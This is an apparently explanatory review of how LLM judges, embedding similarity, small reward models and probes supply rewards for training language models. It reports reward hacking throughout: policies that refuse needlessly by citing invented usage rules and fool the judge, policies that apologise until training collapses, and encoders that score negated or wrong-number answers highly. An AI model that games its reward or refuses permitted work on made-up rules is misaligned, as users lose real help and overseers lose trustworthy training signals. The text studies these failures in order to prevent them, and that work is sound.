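Judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning were much harder to game. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone agreed with the gold judge nearly as often, at least at 4 billion parameters, but policies trained against them got high scores from them and not from the gold judge. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 4B that reasoned, with no fine-tuning, soon gave the policies trained against it higher scores, while their gold scores improved only a little.

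Rubrics didn't have the same effect. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received it both during its own training and while training policies. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement by 19 points, but a fine-tuned judge's by only two. The fine-tuned judge then had slightly higher agreement than the best reasoning judge, yet policies still gamed it. Its rubrics listed what to look for in an answer, but not how to check for it.

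Longer reasoning made the judge harder to game. Policies trained against the judge that wrote 43 tokens earned high rewards sooner and showed more severe reward hacking than those trained against the judge that wrote 200. The overall pattern held with pairwise judging. The pairwise reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge, and again only training against the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge continued to favour.

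### Why benchmark agreement is a poor guide to training

A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics over the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but that would be the wrong choice according to the gold standard's scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar gap for reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well a model picks the best of several answers, but it is necessary, not sufficient, for reinforcement learning. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that the answers in a benchmark can differ a lot from the policy's own. For example, Liu and colleagues' 738 test answers probably contained few refusals based on invented rules.

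Even two reasoning judges with similar accuracy can have very different effects on the policy they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, the judge that had raised a policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The two judges' accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and rewards rose steadily in both cases. The policy kept improving on a range of tests when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. The prompts came from ordinary chat, whereas RRM-32B's earlier success was on questions that mostly had definite answers, so it may judge those questions well but be exploitable on chat prompts.

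Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and one reply is sympathetic while the other is cold. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but says it chose that reply for its bulleted list. A benchmark counts this as a success, but in training, a policy could satisfy this judge by adding bullet points.

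They measured how often this happens by having Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. For gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues' gold standard, the figure was 37.9%. Thinking first usually lowered the rate, from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 29.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but its true rate is probably higher because it also wrote the reference reasons.

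Lai and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the policies it trained, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. When they counted a verdict as correct only if both the label and the reasons were right, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The exact values don't mean much because they come from a handful of judges, several of them the researchers' own, but the difference is large.

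Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share fell to 29.2% when the judge earned a reward only if its reasons matched as well. The policy's average score across eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 before training to 59.4 with the judge rewarded for verdicts alone, and to 61.7 with the judge rewarded for both.

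In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same decline by comparing a judge's reasons with reasons written by people. They broke each human explanation into separate points and counted how many the judge also raised. Training on verdicts alone reduced the share of human points the judge raised from 25% to 21%, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons increased it to 37%. After verdict-only training, 62% of the judge's points praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%, because the judge could often get the verdict right without checking.

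One of their examples resembles the weakness that Liu and colleagues' policy exploited. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right answer, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini credited the answer whose heading said it met the limit. A policy trained against a judge like o3-mini could learn to include such a heading and ignore the limit.

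### Two explanations of the rising gold scores

One explanation of Liu and colleagues' results is that reasoning makes a better judge. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges found flaws in them that the gold judge didn't share, so the policies' gold scores fell. The reasoning judges seem to have had fewer such flaws, and those that reasoned longer seem to have had even fewer. To earn high rewards from them, a policy had to find a strategy good enough to fool a much larger model, which took at least 700 steps, judging by the gold scores. Some of the slow rise before that point may have been real improvement.

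The other explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses. A judge that imitates thousands of examples of the gold judge's reasoning may also learn to accept a claimed rule without checking it. The results at 4 billion parameters support this. Imitation raised agreement by less than a point over reinforcement learning alone, but it determined whether the policies' tricks also worked on the gold judge. Imitation therefore seems to have changed the kind of mistakes the judge made more than the number.

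The experiment on reasoning length doesn't settle the question. A judge that writes 982 tokens has more room to check an answer, but it has also learned from much longer examples of the gold judge's reasoning and so may copy it more closely. Nor can the gold scores decide between the explanations, because a judge's error has two parts:

judge's score − true quality = (judge's score − gold score) + (gold score − true quality)

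Training a judge on the gold judge's labels or reasoning can reduce only its disagreement with the gold judge, not the gold judge's own errors. Suppose a needless refusal deserves a 1 and the gold judge gives it a 9. A perfect copy of the gold judge also gives it a 9, so its measured error is zero even though its score is eight points too high. As the trained judge gets closer to the gold judge, a growing share of the errors left for a policy to exploit are the gold judge's own.

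Both explanations are probably partly right. The imitated reasoning removed many of the small judges' own errors, so the policies exploited errors that those judges shared with the gold judge. Similar strategies also worked on GPT-4.1, so at least some of these weaknesses aren't unique to gpt-oss-120b. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key, which is a firmer gold standard, and found that their policy also learned to game a judge that reasoned at length.

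### What human graders would add

Liu and colleagues' experiment used no human graders apart from the researchers who read the outputs. A fuller check would resemble LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, a project that trained a language model with several reward models, then compared the results using votes from real users.

People could do something similar here by rating 100 answers from every hundredth step of a 1,200-step run. At $1 each, the 1,200 ratings would cost far less than the training, and they would be enough to estimate the share of acceptable answers at each of those steps to within about ten percentage points. They would show whether the policy improved at all before the sharp rise, roughly when the refusals took over, and how the Qwen policies earned their high gold scores despite doing less well on Arena-Hard.

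The graders would need careful instructions. They might reward evasive refusals, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and might believe an invented usage policy if they don't know the model's real one. They should therefore see the real policy and judge whether the answer does what the user asked.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could also train one reasoning judge on human reasons and another on a model's reasons, train a policy against each, and have people grade what both policies write. Wang and colleagues have done part of this. A policy trained against their judge, which learned from human reasons, scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for a policy whose judge learned from verdicts alone. But these scores come from the second version of Arena-Hard, which is graded by an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues' policy had scored 89.6% on the same benchmark by refusing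 to write.

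## How embedding-based rewards work and what they achieve

A policy games a reasoning judge by writing text that the judge accepts as true or relevant. An embedding-based reward replaces the judge with a program that converts the answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from them. This is usually faster than running an LLM judge, and the same answer gets the same score each time, but developers have to supply either a reference answer for each prompt or a set of labelled pairs.

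### From text to cosine similarity

The model that produces an embedding is called an encoder, and it is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It splits the text into tokens and represents each one by a list of numbers, or vector. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens around it, so the word "float" gets different vectors in a sentence about ice and a sentence about shares. Averaging the final vectors gives the embedding, a single vector for the whole text, though some encoders use only the last token's vector.

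An encoder's training determines which texts it places close together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a reward for Tibetan text using an encoder they trained on Chinese sentences and their Tibetan translations. Training pulled each sentence towards its own translation and pushed it away from the other sentences in the batch. Because a sentence and its translation share hardly any characters, the encoder learned to place sentences by meaning.

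Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the formula is the same.

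An answer can have a high similarity and still be wrong. Two explanations of why ice floats share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity will probably be high even if one of them is wrong.

### Similarity to a reference answer

The simplest embedding-based reward is the cosine similarity, s, between the policy's answer and a reference answer. Because even poor answers on the right subject can score well above zero, Zhang and colleagues set a threshold, t, and stretched the remaining range to run from 0 to 1:

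reward = 0 if s ≤ t

reward = (s − t) / (1 − t) if s > t

Suppose the reference answer to the ice question says that water expands as it freezes and so becomes less dense. If the density answer has a similarity of 0.86 to this reference and the threshold is 0.6, its reward is (0.86 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.65. If the air-bubble answer has a similarity of 0.70, its reward is 0.25, so the preference label is "the density answer is better". Two answers that both fall below the threshold tie at zero and give no label.

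GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the stretching if every answer in the group is above the threshold. If some answers fall below it, the policy learns nothing from differences among those answers. The threshold also changes how much similarity counts in the total reward when developers add other rewards.

Zhang and colleagues used this reward to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They first trained it to imitate 5,000 examples, then used GRPO on the rest of the data, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In translation, average similarity to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

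A model trained to imitate all the same data did better on both measures, with a similarity of 0.83 and a BLEU score of 0.60. GPT-5.2 also preferred the imitation model's translations, by 59.2% to 33.5%. But the model trained with the embedding reward forgot less of what it already knew, scoring 47.0 on a Chinese reading test against 41.8 for the imitation model. For headlines, GPT-5.2 preferred the embedding-reward model, by 51.2% to 35.1%, even though its headlines had less word overlap with the references. That may be because an article can have many good headlines, but the only evidence that these were better is an LLM judge's preference.

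### Explanations, toy tasks and answer labels

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) compared an embedding reward directly with an LLM judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam, using tutors' explanations as references. Nearly all explanations had high cosine similarity to each other, so the reward subtracted the similarity between the model's explanation and an average explanation from its similarity to the tutor's, then multiplied the difference by four. An explanation with a similarity of 0.90 to the tutor's and 0.72 to the average one would earn 4 × (0.90 − 0.72) = 0.72.

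They then trained other versions in which a different reward took the place of this one. Three LLM judges compared the resulting explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings:

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity plus word overlap | 1542 |
| Word overlap | 1507 |
| LLM judge | 1481 |
| None (starting model) | 1467 |

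With a 74-point lead over the version trained with an LLM judge, the embedding version should win about 60% of their comparisons. But this result is partly circular. The researchers argue for embeddings because LLM judges are biased and inconsistent, yet they used LLM judges to decide which explanations were better. If those judges favored the orderly style of the tutors' explanations, the embedding version could have won by learning that style.

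Accuracy on the questions themselves avoids this problem. The models trained with the three rewards were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.581 with embeddings and 0.580 with either word overlap or the LLM judge, well above the starting model's 0.465. However, every trained model also received a separate reward for choosing the right answer, which probably accounts for most of the gain.

A stronger model can write the references instead of a person. In Plashchinsky (2025), *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, GPT-4o-mini wrote reference outputs for five simple tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word, and small GPT-2 models received rewards based on how similar their outputs were to these references. When the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the models almost never received a reward, so they learned almost nothing. With the similarity reward, near misses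 received partial credit and average rewards rose. The higher rewards don't by themselves show that the models got more answers right, because the two rewards measure success differently.

The strongest claim comes from *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning* (Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. Its method bases the reward on a weighted distance between the embeddings of the policy's answer and the correct label. On one reasoning task, this matched reinforcement learning with rewards based on the true answers. The method needs no program to check answers, but it still needs the labels. It would therefore be most useful where developers have good example answers but no reliable way to test whether a new answer matches them.

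### Checking an answer point by point

One vector for a whole answer can hide the omission of an important point. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, addressed this by breaking the text into pieces. Their policy takes a video clip and explains what the speaker is feeling. GPT-5 first extracted short cues from each clip's reference explanation, such as "furrowed brows" or "shaky voice". During training, a program split the policy's reasoning into clauses and embedded each one. It then found the clause most similar to each cue and applied the threshold formula with t = 0.5. To get the reward, it averaged the results within each type of cue and summed the averages.

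They compared this with two rewards from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The judge scored the whole explanation from 1 to 10 for one reward and checked the cues one at a time for the other.

| Added reward | Average score on nine emotion datasets | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.87 | – |
| Judge scoring the whole explanation | 77.75 | 0.15 s |
| Judge checking each cue | 78.28 | 0.35 s |
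| Embedding similarity to the cues | 79.45 | 0.07 s |

This is better evidence than a comparison decided by LLM judges because the scores come from the datasets' own emotion labels, although a language model converted the policy's words into "positive" or "negative" for four of the datasets. The judge that checked each cue is also a fair baseline because it had the same reference material as the embedding reward.

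The embedding reward's lead is small, though. It beat the judge that checked each cue by 0.9 to 1.6 points across all three groups of tasks. Its lead over the judge that scored whole explanations comes entirely from the four datasets on basic emotions, and that judge did slightly better on the other two groups. The embedding reward took about half as long as the faster judge, which is a smaller saving than we might expect from a method that doesn't generate text. A judge that wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning would presumably have been much slower.

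### Learning what kind of similarity matters

Cosine similarity treats every difference from the reference in the same way, but readers care about some differences more than others. PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters, learns from examples which ones affect quality. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained it on about 19,000 answers, each with a reference answer and a rating from 1 to 5. PrefBERT reads the reference and the answer together and turns them into a single embedding, h. The reward is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the numbers in h:

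reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant b and the encoder itself so that the reward matches the rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. A rating of 4, for example, becomes a target of 0.75. To make a preference label, a developer scores two answers against the same reference and picks the one with the higher score.

The researchers then used PrefBERT and three other rewards to train Qwen2.5 policies on open-ended questions and instructions. One of the others, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of individual tokens in the answer and the reference, with no training on ratings. GPT-4 graded the policies' answers from 1 to 5:

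| Reward used in training | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model with 3 billion parameters, no reference | 3.79 | 3.99 |

GPT-4 rated both policies lower after training on BERTScore than before. PrefBERT improved both and nearly matched a reward model 20 times its size. The ratings PrefBERT learned from therefore seem to matter a great deal for open-ended tasks.

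An LLM judge again did the main grading, but Li and colleagues also asked people for their preferences. Like the judge, the human raters preferred answers from the policies trained with PrefBERT to those from policies trained on word overlap or BERTScore. The raters also found the answers from the policy trained with the larger reward model long and wordy, so GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may have inflated that policy's score.

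### A small reward model on frozen embeddings

A developer with labelled pairs but no reference answers can train a small reward model that takes embeddings as its input. The encoder stays frozen, which means that training doesn't change it. In the simplest version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, e, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

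score = w · e

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (e_A − e_B)))

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and training has set the weights to (2, −1). If answer A's embedding is (0.9, 0.2) and answer B's is (0.4, 0.7), their scores are 1.6 and 0.1, and the probability that A wins is about 0.82. For a new pair, the answer with the higher score is labelled as preferred. Training moves the weights towards whatever distinguishes the winners from the losers.

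*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model's probabilities don't have to be accurate as long as the better answer gets the higher score. An ordinary classifier trained to sort single answers into winners and losers can therefore serve as the reward model. Ranking answers correctly is enough for making preference labels or picking the best of several answers, but not quite enough for GRPO, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

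Training a reward model on embeddings can be much faster than fine-tuning a language model. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with fewer than 600,000 parameters on embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B. Once the embeddings had been computed, training on 10,000 samples and testing on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B itself as a reward model took 79 minutes on a GPU. Developers can also save the embeddings and reuse them, so scoring a million test answers with a new reward model takes about a minute.

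The small reward models outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-2 throughout, and their results varied less from run to run. They matched or beat the fine-tuned Gemma 2B when labels were few or very noisy, and they matched it on harmlessness. On helpfulness they fell behind, and Gemma 2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels. A larger reward model served as the gold standard, so no LLM judge was involved. The tests covered only the ranking and selection of existing answers, so they don't show what happens when a policy trains against such a small model.

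Sun and colleagues point out that a language model already produces embeddings as it writes, so using them to score its answers can take almost no extra compute. This works for choosing among a finished model's answers. But the policy's embeddings change during reinforcement learning, so a developer would also need to run a frozen copy.

Freezing the encoder limits what the reward model can learn. *OR Else* (2026) put a network of about a million parameters on top of a compressed 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the network on 8,000 pairs. The network ranked only 60% to 61% of pairs correctly, even though it was tested on pairs it had trained on.

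The pairs don't always have to come from annotators. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used image captions from the web as the better answers and altered versions of them as the worse ones. A small scorer learned more from these pairs than from the same number of pairs in a curated preference dataset. But the scorer learns whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, so a developer who alters only the facts in a caption shouldn't expect it to learn about tone.

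### Reading a preference from inside a judge

An LLM judge may contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these activations, such as which of two answers people prefer, without changing the judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, compared a probe with a judge's stated verdicts. They took a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, showed it pairs of answers in both orders and trained a probe on 3,349 human labels. They also used the same labels to fine-tune the whole model. These are the shares of 590 new pairs on which each agreed with people:

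| Test pairs | Stated verdict | Fine-tuned judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.893 |
| JudgeBench | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
| Safety (PKU) | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| All 590 pairs | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The overall figures include a fourth benchmark, LLMBar. The probe had only 41 trainable parameters, whereas fine-tuning updated 23.6 billion. Fine-tuning did worst overall because it worsened the judge's safety verdicts. The researchers used a standard recipe without tuning it and don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

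Probes helped most where a superficial feature misled the judge. On LLMBar's hardest pairs, which make the worse answer look better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time on average. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of this gain may come from learning that the better answer in this test is usually shorter, because always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, still far above both the verdicts and the 50.7% reached by probes trained on shuffled labels.

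On JudgeBench, where length doesn't reveal which answer is better, probes did no better on average than combining the judge's verdicts from both answer orders. They also gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. A probe can recover a judgment that the judge failed to express, but only if the judge has the knowledge needed to make it.

### Training on labels from a probe

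Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probes to label training data. They labelled the same LLMBar pairs in three ways, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each set with DPO, and measured how often each policy ranked new pairs correctly. Accuracy was 0.463 with the judge's verdicts, 0.787 with the probe's labels and 0.825 with the true labels. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were better, the gain was much smaller, from 0.906 to 0.931. Neither test used an LLM judge for grading, but the LLMBar test had only 80 pairs.

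Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used probes to stretch a small budget for human labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect about 500 labelled pairs.
2. Run the model on each answer and record the activations of a few middle layers at the last token.
3. Train a probe to give preferred answers a high probability and rejected answers a low one.
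4. Score both answers in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, label the one with the higher probability as better, and train the policy on these labels.

For a small model, training a probe on its activations works better than asking it to judge. Qwen3 0.6B chose the preferred answer about half the time on all three datasets tested, no better than guessing, while a probe on its activations was right 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1% of the time. As judges, larger models closed the gap on two of the datasets, and Qwen3 14B was right 89.9% of the time on one of them. On the third, Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, even Qwen3 14B judged no better than chance. Probes reached 57% to 62% there, close to the 63% rate at which human annotators agree with each other.

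Labels that are wrong 40% of the time can still be useful in bulk. By the square rule for random label noise, they carry about 1/25 as much information as clean labels, so 50,000 of them should be worth about 2,000 clean ones. Galatolo and Beloucif found something close to this when they trained policies with DPO. Training on the probe's 50,000 labels worked better than training on 500 original labels for four of the five models, but the original labels worked better once there were somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them. The match may be partly luck, because a probe's errors aren't random.

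An LLM judge, Qwen2.5 14B, decided nearly all of these contests. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge the tension in relying on an LLM judge while proposing probes for groups whose preferences such judges represent badly. In a small check, four people rated 250 pairs of answers, and their preferences agreed in direction with the judge's.

### What repeatability means here

Han and colleagues call their reward deterministic. With a frozen encoder and a fixed reference, nothing in the calculation is random, so the same answer should always get the same score. A probe is also repeatable, because it reads the judge's activations before the judge samples any text. Rounding can still change the last digits of a score, but this would only reverse a label if two scores were almost equal.

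The training run as a whole still varies, because the policy samples its answers at random. Pappone and colleagues describe the policy trained with an LLM judge as less stable than the one trained on embeddings, but they measured stability by having LLM judges grade the models repeatedly, which is weak evidence about training. The lower variation that Sun and colleagues found between runs is more convincing, but they were training reward models, not policies.

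A repeatable score can also depend on arbitrary choices. Every score would change if a different tutor had written the reference or the developer had picked a different encoder. GRPO can magnify the effect of these choices because it turns even tiny score differences within a group into full-sized advantages. If several answers are equally good, a noisy judge might rank them differently the next time, but an encoder will give the same wording the highest score every time.

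### What the methods need, and where they don't fit

With an embedding-based reward, most of the work is done before training, when someone writes a reference answer for each prompt. That reference is then used to score every answer the policy writes to the prompt, which takes much less effort than judging each answer separately. But the policy learns the reference's faults, and an answer that improves on the reference loses reward for being different. Plashchinsky notes that a model rewarded for similarity to a stronger model's output will copy that model's errors and can't systematically surpass it.

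Reference similarity works best when good answers resemble each other, as translations of a sentence usually do. It doesn't suit open-ended requests, where good answers can differ widely. If the prompt asks for a poem about winter and the reference is a solemn sonnet about frost, a funny poem about a broken boiler will score badly even if it is good. A developer could write several references and reward similarity to the closest one, but no practical number of references would cover all the good poems.

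Small reward models and probes don't need a reference, so they can score a poem unlike any before it. But they learn from a limited set of labeled pairs. If those pairs contain only solemn poems, the labels give no information about what makes a funny one good.

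## Whether embedding-based rewards resist exploitation

Embedding-based rewards seem to resist persuasion, but a policy can still raise its reward without improving its answers, by finding poor ones that score well. Three claims support their robustness: there is no verdict for an answer to argue against, the reward depends on similarity to a reference answer, and the same answer always gets the same score. All three are largely true of rewards based on a reference, but they don't prevent this kind of exploitation.

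### Persuasion and optimisation

A policy can persuade a judge that treats its statements as true, as when Liu and colleagues' policy invented a rule to justify its refusals. An embedding-based reward measures the answer's similarity to a reference answer, and the encoder doesn't accept or reject statements. Adding an invented rule changes the embedding, and will probably lower the reward if the reference answer mentions no such rule.

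Training reinforces any feature that tends to raise scores, so a policy can exploit a reward model without having to persuade a judge. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed, even though there was no verdict for it to dispute.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that policies also exploited rewards that counted the words an answer shared with a reference, learning to write disfluent text that scored highly. Rewards based on similarity of meaning reduced this considerably, because relevant words without a fluent context no longer scored so well.

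### Opposite meanings, similar embeddings

A similarity reward gives the reference answer the highest possible score, so no trick can score higher than an exact copy of a good answer. But policies rarely write exact copies, so the reward also has to rank imperfect answers correctly.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example where this fails. The sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" has a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Cao compared the original with this paraphrase and with a negated version of itself. These are the cosine similarities from five of the nine encoders in the example:

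| Encoder | Paraphrase | Negated version |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. Suppose the original is the reference answer and the reward uses bge-base with the threshold formula and a threshold of 0.6. The paraphrase earns (0.88 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.70, and the negated sentence earns 0.90, so the preference label would favor the negated sentence. In a GRPO group of these two answers, the negated sentence would get an advantage of +1 and the paraphrase −1.

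The problem is less severe on average. Cao repeated the comparison on a dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated 0.8 or above, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77% of the time, but for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about 52% of the time.

One word affects the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 40-word sentence about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their embeddings have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one version raises it to 0.98.

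Numbers cause similar problems. Suppose a reference answer says "give 5 mg twice a day". An answer that says "give 50 mg twice a day" differs by one character but could be dangerous, while "the patient needs five milligrams every twelve hours" is correct but shares hardly any wording. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders can tell such answers apart, using financial figures rather than doses. In one example, the question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two answers give Alice's stake as 20% and 5%. Across 13 encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, and results for four-digit numbers were at chance.

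This test is harder than comparing an answer with a reference answer that states the number itself, because the encoder has to represent which values "over 15%" allows. But *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 encoders, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. An encoder like that may well place 50 closer to 5 than to 49.

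These blind spots do harm when a policy gets a fact backwards, because it can still raise its reward by copying the reference's wording and style, and the error barely lowers the reward. They aren't always exploitable, because adding "not" to an answer that already matches the reference doesn't raise the reward.

Rewards may handle negation better if they make better use of the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed both images and text, and found that adding "not" moved a text's embedding vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding contained the negation, but the similarity score didn't reflect it. Cao's remedy gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that separate paraphrases from negations. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the encoder on contrasting sentences, which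 Cao warns may make the encoder worse at other tasks.

An LLM that scores similarity can have the same weakness. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), the best of the language models tested, Llama 3.1, gave overly high similarity scores to reports that differed by a negation. Unlike an ordinary encoder, an LLM judge can at least be instructed to look for negations.

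### Directions that raise the score

A small reward model on frozen embeddings scores an answer as w · e, a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. If a change in wording moves the embedding by d, the score changes by

w · d = |w| × |d| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and d. The score rises whenever this angle is less than 90 degrees, whether or not the answer has improved. Quality affects the score only through the labels that set the weights.

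In the earlier example, the weights are (2, −1) and answer A's embedding, (0.9, 0.2), scores 1.6. If deleting a warning from the answer moves its embedding by (0.1, −0.3), the score rises by 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.5, even when the reader needed the warning. Repeatability doesn't prevent this, because the same edit raises the score by the same amount every time.

*HARVE* looked for such directions in eight reward models whose last step is this same weighted sum, though the rest of each model is a fine-tuned language model. For each type of exploit, the researchers took the pairs where the reward model preferred the altered answer to the good one. They averaged the differences between the two answers' internal vectors and scaled the result to length 1, giving a "hacking direction", v. They then subtracted the part of the weights that lies along it:

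new w = w − α(w · v)v

When α is 1, moving along v no longer changes the score. In the example, the weights become (1.5, 0.5), and deleting the warning doesn't raise the score. But answer A's lead over answer B, whose embedding is (0.4, 0.7), shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, because differences along v had also helped separate a good answer from a bad one.

With roughly 20 example pairs per type of exploit, the edits raised the reward models' accuracy, meaning the share of pairs on which they preferred the good answer, by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted exploits. Retraining the reward models on the same examples helped much less. Accuracy on other exploits mostly held steady after the edits. Length can't explain the results on the targeted exploits, because the altered answers were only about 1% longer than the good ones. The researchers chose an α above 1 for all eight models,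 which makes the score fall along the hacking directions.

The study shows that a learned linear reward can have directions that raise the score without raising quality, and that developers can remove some of them. But it tested fixed pairs of answers, and a policy trained against an edited reward model could exploit other directions, since each edit removed only three or four.

Similarity to a reference is also a linear reward. If every embedding has length 1, cosine similarity is r · e, a weighted sum of the entries of the response's embedding, e, with the entries of the reference's embedding, r, as weights. These weights change with every prompt, so a trick that works for one reference may fail for the next. This makes exploitation harder than with a small reward model, which applies the same weights to every prompt. A policy can still exploit whatever the references have in common.

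### Generic text, copying and keyword stuffing

A similarity reward can favour vague answers when the policy is uncertain about the reference. The expected reward is the dot product of the answer's embedding with the probability-weighted average of the possible reference embeddings, so it is highest when the answer's embedding points towards that average. Take two equally likely references with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Committing to one gives a reward of 1 or 0, with an expected value of 0.5. An answer with an embedding halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71 every time. Even a policy that assigns 70% probability to one reference does better by hedging, with an expected reward of 0.76 against 0.70, provided it can write text with the right embedding.

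Pappone and colleagues partly corrected for this by subtracting each explanation's similarity to an average explanation. The correction removes the reward for sounding like an explanation in general, but not the reward for sounding like a typical explanation of the topic. They acknowledge that a policy could still game their reward in ways they hadn't foreseen.

The clearest evidence of losses in training comes from Li and colleagues, who compared word overlap (ROUGE-L), token embeddings (BERTScore) and their trained encoder, PrefBERT, using the same references. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 or four of the researchers rated at least 4 out of 5. The researchers rated only the larger policies' answers.

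| Reward | 1.5B policy, GPT-4 | 3B policy, GPT-4 | 3B policy, people |
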